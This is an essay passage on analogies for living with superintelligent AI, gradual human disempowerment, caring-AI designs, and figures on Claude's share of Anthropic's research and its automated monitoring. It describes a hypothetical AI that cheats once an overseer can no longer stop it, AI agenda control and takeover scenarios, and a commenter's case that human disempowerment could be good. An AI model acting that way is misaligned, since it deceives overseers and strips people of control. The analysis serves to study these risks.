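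Noah Smith's *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) compares living alongside something more intelligent than people to living with a tiger. Smith's pet rabbit bit his finger when he put his hand in the way of a towel it was trying to move. The cut needed only washing and a plaster, but he wrote that if the rabbit had been a tiger, he would be dead. People generally keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, so that they can train them and, if necessary, hold them down. Until now nobody has had to apply this rule to intelligence, because nothing on Earth was more intelligent than people. Smith thinks that is ending, and that we will spend the rest of our lives "sleeping next to a tiger".

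Smith's rabbit bit him by accident, so his argument doesn't depend on hostility, or even on indifference like that of Hawking's engineer. A mistake by something powerful can kill you even if it is fond of you. But people live with animals much stronger than themselves. A horse can weigh half a tonne and kill its rider by stumbling, and most riders accept the risk. They can manage horses because people bred horses to be manageable and because riders are better at planning than horses are. With a superintelligent system, we would have the first advantage only if developers had made the system manageable, and we wouldn't have the second.

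### The life of a house cat

Elon Musk compared AI to a pet owner at a technology conference in 2016. Trusted Reviews quotes him as saying that in the "benign situation" people would be so far below AI in intelligence that they would be like a pet or a house cat. He didn't like the idea, and Business Insider (2016) reported that he was already proposing to join brains to computers with a "neural lace" that might be inserted through the jugular vein.

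A good owner's cat lives well. It has food, a warm place to sleep and a vet. The owner has also probably had it neutered, decides whether it may go outside, and takes it along when the family moves to another city. When it is old and in pain, the owner and the vet choose the day it dies. All these decisions may be right for the cat, and a loving owner will make them more carefully, but the cat still has no part in them. This is why Sparrow counts even well-kept pets as unfree.

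People in the same position as pet cats might have excellent health and long lives. An AI might limit the number of births so that everyone had plenty, keep people away from dangerous places, and decide when treatment should stop. Unlike cats, people would understand what they were not allowed to decide, and many would mind, so the comparison probably understates what they would lose.

The pet comparison may also overstate how safe humans would be. A pet is safe because somebody wants it, and American shelters still put down hundreds of thousands of unwanted cats and dogs every year. There are more animals than homes for them, generally without anyone having intended it.

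### A mother who hears the baby cry

At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Hinton said companies were wrong to try to keep people dominant and AI submissive, Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. Hinton argued that systems much smarter than us would find ways around this, and could control us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" instead. He compared AI to a mother and humans to her baby, and said he knew of no other case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one.

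A cat can get its owner out of bed by mewing, but the owner can shut the bedroom door and go back to sleep. A baby's cry is much harder to ignore. In an interview with Zhao (2025), who founded the Chinese technology publication TMTPost, Hinton said that evolution had strongly shaped mothers to respond. He explained that a mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for looking after the baby, and she genuinely cares about it. He has also mentioned the social pressure on mothers. The baby only has to make its distress known to someone who is already strongly motivated to relieve it. It doesn't need to understand those motives or be able to punish her for ignoring it.

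Natural selection produced those motives because a baby carries its mother's genes, and mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. No such process makes an AI's survival depend on the survival of the people it looks after. The instinct isn't automatic in people either. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* objects that parenthood changes the brain, that parents often learn to love a child over time, and that experiences vary widely. A developer who wanted to reproduce maternal care in an AI would have to reproduce this learning too, and perhaps also the scrutiny from neighbours who notice when a baby is neglected.

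Hinton said in 2026 that developers might get AI to care more about people than about itself "because we're still in control", an advantage no baby has over its mother.

### What a baby does not decide

A baby can decide when its mother gets up in the night, but not where the family lives, whether she changes her job or how she votes. Its influence concerns its own needs, so an AI that treated people the same way could respond whenever they needed something and still make all the decisions that shape civilisation. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, Hinton used a slide at a conference in Toronto to express the hope that AI would want people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential".

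Real babies grow up, and good parents hand over more decisions each year. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik for the view that good care aims to support the other person's developing agency. He also cites the writer Brian Christian's observation that carers often override what someone wants in the moment for that person's own good. Nobody objects when a carer does this to stop a toddler from drinking bleach, but a carer who overruled a whole electorate for its own good would be ruling it.

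Christian's other worry is that AI might spoil us, giving us whatever we ask for until we can do little for ourselves. Rousse thinks present systems mostly do cater to people this way. He fears that people who let AI settle their choices, write their letters and arrange their meetings will lose practice in working out what matters to them and in keeping promises to each other. People could then keep a formal say but have fewer and fewer views of their own to express. He recommends that designers ask whether a system helps users put a concern into words or does it for them.

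The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's mother comparison was the wrong way to frame the matter, and that nobody should have to give up their dignity or agency. Her objection is a good one if humans must remain babies. A better comparison might be a carer and an adult with a learning disability. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision is not enough to show that a person can't decide for themselves. A carer can be much more able than the person in their care and still have a duty to let them choose, but here again the law imposes that duty from outside.

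### Building the instinct

Yann LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of one he had advocated for years. The Decoder describes his proposal as AI that can act only to achieve the goals its designers set, within fixed guardrails. These range from broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans, to very simple ones, such as not waving an arm about near people while holding a kitchen knife. He regards the guardrails as the AI equivalent of instincts, and notes that parental instincts in humans and many other species also lead to kindness towards other animals.

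The first question for a designer is how much weight a system should give to care relative to its other goals. Csaba Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies this in a tiny simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water, and a neural network has two steps to bring it. The network also earns a reward for a separate task, and the water is sometimes poisoned. A separate part of the network scores each possible action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that lead to less harm, whether immediate or later. When the water is poisoned and two steps are left, working on the separate task does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores only 0.2, while replacing the water scores 1.

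One could multiply an action's value to the network by this score. Suppose that helping is worth 3 and scores 1, while the network's own task is worth *x* and scores 0.2. The network will neglect the thirsty person whenever

0.2*x* > 3,

that is, whenever *x* is greater than 15. A large enough reward always outbids care of this kind. Balogh instead uses a veto. If any available action scores at least 0.5, the network may choose only among actions that do, however much it would gain from the others. In his tests the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. LeCun's safeguard for Russell's coffee robot, as an extra reward for leaving people unharmed, would be open to the same outbidding that the veto prevents.

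Balogh also proves that if a network's goal and information don't depend on what happens to other people, it learns exactly the same behaviour when the labels for harm and help are switched. Somebody outside the network therefore has to supply the care. In his world, the designer does this by fixing a list of harms that the network can't change. The list contains poisoning and unanswered requests for water, which works well enough for a baby. For people to keep their say, the list would also have to include ignoring a vote and settling a question that people wanted to settle themselves, which are much harder to define.

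Hinton thinks a caring AI would keep its caring instinct even if it could rewrite its own code. He argued in Tenerife that a tired mother may wish her baby would stop crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct to care, because she knows the baby would suffer. This reasoning is sound for a system that already cares, but it also implies that a system with a bad goal would keep that goal too, so developers would need to get the care right early. Balogh shows that care can survive further learning and a growing reward while the veto and the rules for updating the network remain protected. He has no general result showing that the network would choose to keep them.

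### People in bear costumes

Joseph Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, treats the second species argument as a reason for caution but dislikes the story of conflict that comes with it. He writes that "tool" and "competitor" bring to mind power and fear, and that inventing a new kind of mind could also call for curiosity and respect. His example is the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a South African kelp forest until a wary octopus reaches out and touches his hand. Carlsmith admits that Foster had little to fear from the octopus.

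Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, filming them, petting them and talking to them, and he refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures but wrong to assume that they saw him the same way.

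Developers train AI systems to seem human, and a system may gain by seeming more human than it is. Cotra points out that companies can train one chatbot to deny having feelings and another to tell its user that it gets sad when they don't talk, so neither statement is good evidence of whether a chatbot has feelings. Similarly, a friendly manner that developers rewarded in training is weaker evidence of a system's motives than a wagging tail is of a dog's.

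Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should treat AI as an enemy. Even enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers, and a system that might harm us could still deserve moral concern. He also doubts that advanced AI will resemble a blank-eyed bear, since it may be funny and gracious and understand us better than our friends do. He advises keeping both the danger and the moral concern in mind. This has a practical benefit that he doesn't spell out, because fear can make people refuse fair agreements, including those they could make while they still have something to offer. Caring about AI is also compatible with taking precautions, just as Treadwell could have loved the bears as much from behind a fence.

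### How to choose between comparisons

Barnett would prefer people to argue directly about AI, but his golden retriever comparison also suggests a good way to test other comparisons, which is to replace the animal with another that fits the known facts equally well. If the conclusion changes, the argument depends on whatever differs between the two animals. Cotra's chimpanzee suggests that AI could be dangerous, while a retriever suggests that it would be devoted to people. The main difference is that people shaped the dog's motives over many generations. The argument then depends on how far training shapes an AI's motives, which can't be learned from either animal.

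A comparison can also suit one stage of AI and not another. A dog may be a reasonable comparison for a coding assistant that its user can stop at any time, since an owner can still confine a dog. Comparing humans to house cats, with AI as the owner, describes a world in which nobody can stop the system. People who disagree about which comparison is right may only be thinking of different periods in AI's development.

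Whether people would be safe is a separate question from whether they would have a say. Tigers frighten people because tigers kill, and house cats reassure them because the cats are comfortable, but neither reaction is about who makes the decisions. The mother in Hinton's comparison offers the most safety, but she gives her children little more say than an owner gives a cat unless she lets them grow up.

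Cotra calls all such analogies "leaky" and wants experiments that could tell them apart. In the same interview, she described one in which a weaker overseer trains a more capable system in a simple environment full of buttons, levers and trapdoors, some of which only the system knows about. The overseer at first accidentally rewards cheating, then notices and punishes it, and the system stops cheating. Later a new chance to cheat appears, and the system can tell that the overseer could not stop it.

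The test has to distinguish calculation from habit. Cotra mentions a DeepMind experiment in which a system learned to hoard one kind of object because it was scarce during training, and kept hoarding it when it was plentiful. More varied training would probably have fixed that. A system that behaved well only until it could safely cheat would be much more worrying, because punishment would have taught it when to cheat rather than not to cheat. If a system passed up a new chance to cheat even though nobody could have stopped it, that would be some evidence for the comparison with a retriever.

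## People whose work is no longer needed: losing influence without a conquest

American farmers bred fewer horses once tractors could do the work, although few of them wished horses any harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society in a similar way. As AI took over human work and judgement step by step, society would need people less and their influence would shrink, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the usual stories of sudden takeover, and need not take centuries.

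### Voting, buying and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. Even a factory owner who doesn't care about his workers has a reason to support clinics and schools, because he needs workers who are healthy enough to turn up and educated enough to read the instructions.

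If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that replace their staff will take customers from companies that don't. Ministries, newspapers and film studios will face similar pressure. As these organizations need people less, people lose the influence they had from being needed. They also have less power to influence organizations deliberately, since people without jobs have less to spend and can't strike.

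Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. A social media company that profits from keeping teenagers awake at night could use AI to get better at it.

People might try to protect their position in one area by using their influence in another, for instance by voting for a law that preserves jobs. But companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the law. If they succeed, they grow richer and can spend more on the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to influence what happens or even to get what they need to live. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend won't prevent this, because such a system can still replace workers.

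### A state that lives on AI revenue

Workers get some of their influence through taxes. Suppose a government raises $70 of every $100 by taxing wages and what wage earners buy. It collects less if the schools are bad or the workforce is ill, and a general strike could bankrupt it. Ministers therefore have to take some notice of the public even between elections.

Now suppose AI does most of the work, and $70 of every $100 in government revenue comes from a few AI companies. A general strike or a school closure would hardly affect the budget. Ministers would instead have to worry about one of those companies moving abroad. People could still vote, and for some time that may be enough to preserve their influence. But if AI also did the work of clerks, police and soldiers, a government that wanted to stop holding elections would need far fewer people to cooperate.

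David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them to produce goods and to fight. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects people without jobs to turn to activism. He thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had time to block roads every day, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse.

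Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, since people would lose political power because they had become such effective protesters. Duvenaud answered that governments now let people move about freely partly because they need them to get to work. That explains why a government might want to restrict protest, but not why it would succeed. A government facing millions of angry people with nothing else to do might give way, particularly if its soldiers were still human.

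Some states might never receive much AI revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company runs the AI, charges local businesses a licence fee that they can deduct from their taxable profits, and books its own profit abroad. Corporate tax therefore collects almost nothing. A 15 per cent tax on robots raises about 1.5 per cent of the country's output, because the robots are in the country, but it doesn't reach the AI profits. A levy on AI revenue raises the most money. Without one, such a country could lose its wage taxes and get little in return, so even a government that wanted to look after its citizens might be unable to afford it.

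*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. The money could pay for pensions and hospitals, but the government still would not need its people, since its income would rise and fall with the use of AI.

### What oil does to governments

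Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil. Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea in the 1970s, arguing that rulers who don't have to raise taxes don't have to answer to taxpayers. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reviewed later research and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. In a field experiment in the Blora district of Indonesia, people monitored their officials more after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall income.

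The statistical link between resource wealth and autocracy is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time and found no sign that dependence on resources undermined democracy or kept autocracies going. Andersen and Ross replied to a later version, which used data going back to 1800. According to Ross's review, they argued that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments seized their oil industries and kept profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect depends on whether the government receives the money. A country whose AI profits all went abroad might then avoid the political effects of oil wealth, but it would also be poor.

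Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced, although the theory is about where its government gets its money. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) tested the theory directly, using better data on government revenue. It found that countries getting most of their revenue from sources other than tax were much less likely to be democratic. It found mixed evidence that collecting more tax makes a country more democratic.

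A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would count as a taxing state in their data. But in the theory, governments bargain with whoever pays them. If six companies paid most of the tax, the government would have to bargain with those six.

The oil evidence is also mainly about autocracies that remained autocracies. Ross found the effect on existing democracies unclear, partly because so few of them have much oil. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it discovered oil, and it has stayed democratic and saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund. Some of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are also established democracies, so Norway is a more relevant example for them than Saudi Arabia. However, Norway still needed its people to do work that oil couldn't, such as teaching children and staffing hospitals. AI might remove that need too, which has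 not happened in any oil state.

Oil states also differ greatly in how their people live. *Token Taxes* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income of about $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare to prevent one.

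Omanis have good public services but very little power over their ruler, so they are a fairly close human example of living well without much say. On this explanation, though, they got those services because they could once threaten to revolt. A ruler with AI police and surveillance might not have to fear a revolt.

### Nobody has to seize anything

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence even if no AI system wants power, whereas most of the arguments from apes involve systems that do. A hospital might let AI arrange its staff rotas, then set its budget, then recommend which wards to close. Each change could be an improvement, and the AI could be honest throughout. After ten years the managers might still approve every recommendation, but none of them would know enough to reject one.

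Like the apes, people would lose out through many scattered decisions, but they would make many of those decisions themselves. The argument also doesn't require AI to be indifferent to people, as the dam builders are to the ants, since the hospital's AI could care a great deal about patients.

Unlike chimpanzees, people have laws, property and institutions, which they can use to tax AI companies, own shares in those companies or forbid an AI to do certain jobs. We can therefore learn very little from the fate of chimpanzees about how well such protections would last, and more from the history of people who once had power and lost it.

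Duvenaud's examples are aristocrats and kings. English aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with land, political connections and often personal ties to the new entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Every Act of the British Parliament still requires the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar future for humanity, in which people are numerous, prosperous and formally in charge but have lost their real influence. It counts this loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence.

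Aristocrats kept their titles and many of their estates for generations after their power began to decline, so law and property gave them some protection. But they lost power to other people, who spoke their language and sometimes married their children, and AI systems might have weaker reasons to be generous toward humans.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could cause a financial crash or a revolution, and either might stop the building of data centres long before people became powerless. Competition would push countries to keep building, since a country that stopped could fall behind its rivals, but that pressure would be weaker if the rivals had the same unrest.

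### Millidge and the median person

In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that nearly everyone already lives with gradual disempowerment. An ordinary worker does a job that somebody else would do equally well. Her shopping doesn't affect prices, and her vote almost never decides an election. Nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones, or whether her job should move abroad. She is still reasonably happy, because she cares about her family, friends and hobbies and has little wish to direct history. Millidge asks why it should matter to her whether the bankers and officials who shape her life are human or AI.

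He adds that she might be better off. The descendants of aristocrats are still richer than average, and they have electricity and modern medicine, which their powerful ancestors lacked. (Duvenaud believes the aristocrats themselves ended up slightly poorer.) If AI spread through the universe and left humanity a billionth of it, people would still have hundreds of galaxies.

The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is collective, though Millidge is right about individuals. A hospital can replace one nurse who stays at home, but if every nurse in the country stays at home, the government has to negotiate. Each nurse benefits from this even if she never goes on strike, because her pay and conditions reflect what nurses could do together. Similarly, a single vote rarely matters, but ten million can remove a government, and politicians behave differently because they know this.

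Millidge accepts that the change would be very bad for humanity as a whole. His comforting picture also assumes that people would still receive income from property or public payments. A large part of Kulveit and colleagues' worry is that they might not.

Millidge names two situations in which people might get nothing: a world run by a single dominant AI that doesn't share our values, and fierce competition among many AIs, which would gradually end any use of resources to support humans. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition also drives people out of their jobs. Millidge hopes that very intelligent AIs would cooperate well enough to avoid the worst of this competition, since they could communicate extremely fast and copy themselves without the errors that evolution depends on. Even if they could cooperate, ordinary workers would have no way to make them do so.

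*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a related complaint, that Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how well today's institutions respond to people. If so, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. They would also find it harder to stop the process, because they would have to work through the same unresponsive institutions.

### What if people own the machines?

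A common objection is that people will own the AI, so they can spend its profits as they like and replace any system that displeases them. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that companies today mostly serve their shareholders, even though few shareholders know what the companies do day to day. He could imagine AI making a few people enormously powerful, but he didn't see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power too.

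If a few rich shareholders ran the world, humanity would not have lost its say, just as it would not have under a human dictator, though that would be little comfort to everyone else. The objection is strong, and the paper's supporters have no decisive answer to it. Duvenaud told Wiblin that this was one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and that people might keep collecting a small income from their property forever.

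One of the paper's authors replied to the reader that competition would push owners to hand over decisions to AI, whatever their legal rights. Suppose a shipping company lets AI set its prices every second, while its rival requires a human to approve each change. The rival will lose business. Its owner can accept the loss and keep requiring human approval, but can't make other companies do the same.

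Another reader asked whether AI systems would end up with all the capital if they earned better returns than people did. Suppose people own 99 per cent of the world's assets, which grow by 5 per cent a year. AI systems own the other 1 per cent, which grows by 10 per cent a year, and both sides reinvest everything. After *t* years, the ratio of human to AI wealth is

99 × (1.05 / 1.10)^*t*,

which falls to 1 after about 99 years. Human wealth would by then have grown more than 120-fold, so people might not feel that anything had gone wrong. After 200 years they would own less than 1 per cent of the total. This can happen only if the law lets AI systems own property, or if the people who own it for them no longer control it. Refusing AI systems property rights would therefore give people some real protection.

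Property rights also depend on somebody enforcing them. Duvenaud imagines a family living contentedly on one acre after the AI economy has grown so much that land and energy are scarce again. The government might come to see the family as criminally decadent, because the same acre could support millions of virtual beings that the government considered more deserving. Governments already take people's land for railways and reservoirs, usually with compensation.

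### A flourishing civilisation without us in charge

A commenter on the paper argued that human disempowerment could be good if it happened gradually and peacefully. The commenter did not see the aristocracy's decline as a tragedy, because most people were not aristocrats and industry made them better off. AI systems, the commenter argued, might likewise have interests that deserve respect. Parents let their children grow up and pursue their own goals, and humanity could do the same for AI, with laws to protect the people who remained.

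Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The animals couldn't have, but people can write the first laws that govern AI systems, and may be able to give those systems reasons to obey. The question is harder to answer for later periods, when AI systems would be far more capable than the people relying on the laws.

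Duvenaud replies that people don't have to choose between themselves and a good future for AI. If they keep their say and come to believe that an AI civilisation would be wonderful, they can decide to create one. If competition determines the outcome instead, he expects it to favour beings that are good at growing, whether or not their lives are worth anything.

This argument is persuasive as long as nobody knows which AI systems, if any, have experiences. It is less persuasive to someone who already believes that AI interests count equally. An eighteenth-century duke could have argued in the same way that the aristocracy should keep power until it was satisfied that ordinary people deserved some. Wiblin raised a similar difficulty, that a future could be good even if no human had endorsed it. Duvenaud thought this possible but very unlikely. Both sides accept that humans would lose their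 say, but they disagree about whether something else could make up for it.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of the RAND Corporation propose a way to measure this kind of loss. They treat a decision as the work of coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the matter by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The table applies the idea to a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are always ten such coalitions.

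| Committee | Coalitions with only humans | Coalitions with no humans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 1 |
| 1 human, 4 AIs | 0 | 4 |

With two AIs on the committee, the three humans can still get their way, but only if they all agree. When a third AI replaces a human, the AIs can decide without the humans. The number and size of the coalitions never change, so Moon and Boudreaux also track who belongs to them.

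People can keep their seats on a decision-making body and still lose influence. If an AI discards two hundred options and leaves three for five humans to vote on, the humans have less control than it appears. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control. The end point of their model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI, so the measure has to include who is in it. Moon and Boudreaux have built a measurement framework and recommend that governments and companies start collecting the figures.

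*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the skills people need to take decisions back from AI. It cites a finding that doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help spot growths in the bowel detected 21 per cent fewer without it. In the model, people's abilities hold up until AI reaches a critical level of capability, then collapse. Making people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but the policy is easy to try, and pilots already practise flying by hand.

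*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more productive but their output no longer reflects their human members' values, important work could drift away from what humans want even though every team still includes a human.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

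The clearest figures on how far reliance on human work has fallen come from Anthropic, an unusual workplace. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

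These figures don't show that Claude made 26 per cent of the decisions. An architect may draw every line of a house while the owner decides how many bedrooms it has and whether to build it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

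Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Staff might reasonably start taking its advice more often, and a supervisor who nearly always accepts that advice has less influence over the research, even if their job title stays the same.

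Supervision has also changed, and software now does most of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further checks, and people examined about 50 of the most serious, or around one in 2,000. Software chose which records people saw, much as in Moon and Boudreaux's agenda control, though it may well have chosen the right ones.

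Anthropic is also among the companies most likely to use AI heavily, so its figures can't be generalized to hospitals, farms or governments. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) mentions the further risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

People were still making the largest decisions. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), reports that in the days before the figures came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, and President Trump rejected new rules. Either man could have changed the pace of the 30,000 agents' work. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's other staff could too unless the company publishes how often they overrule Claude and whether a project can still meet its deadline when they do.
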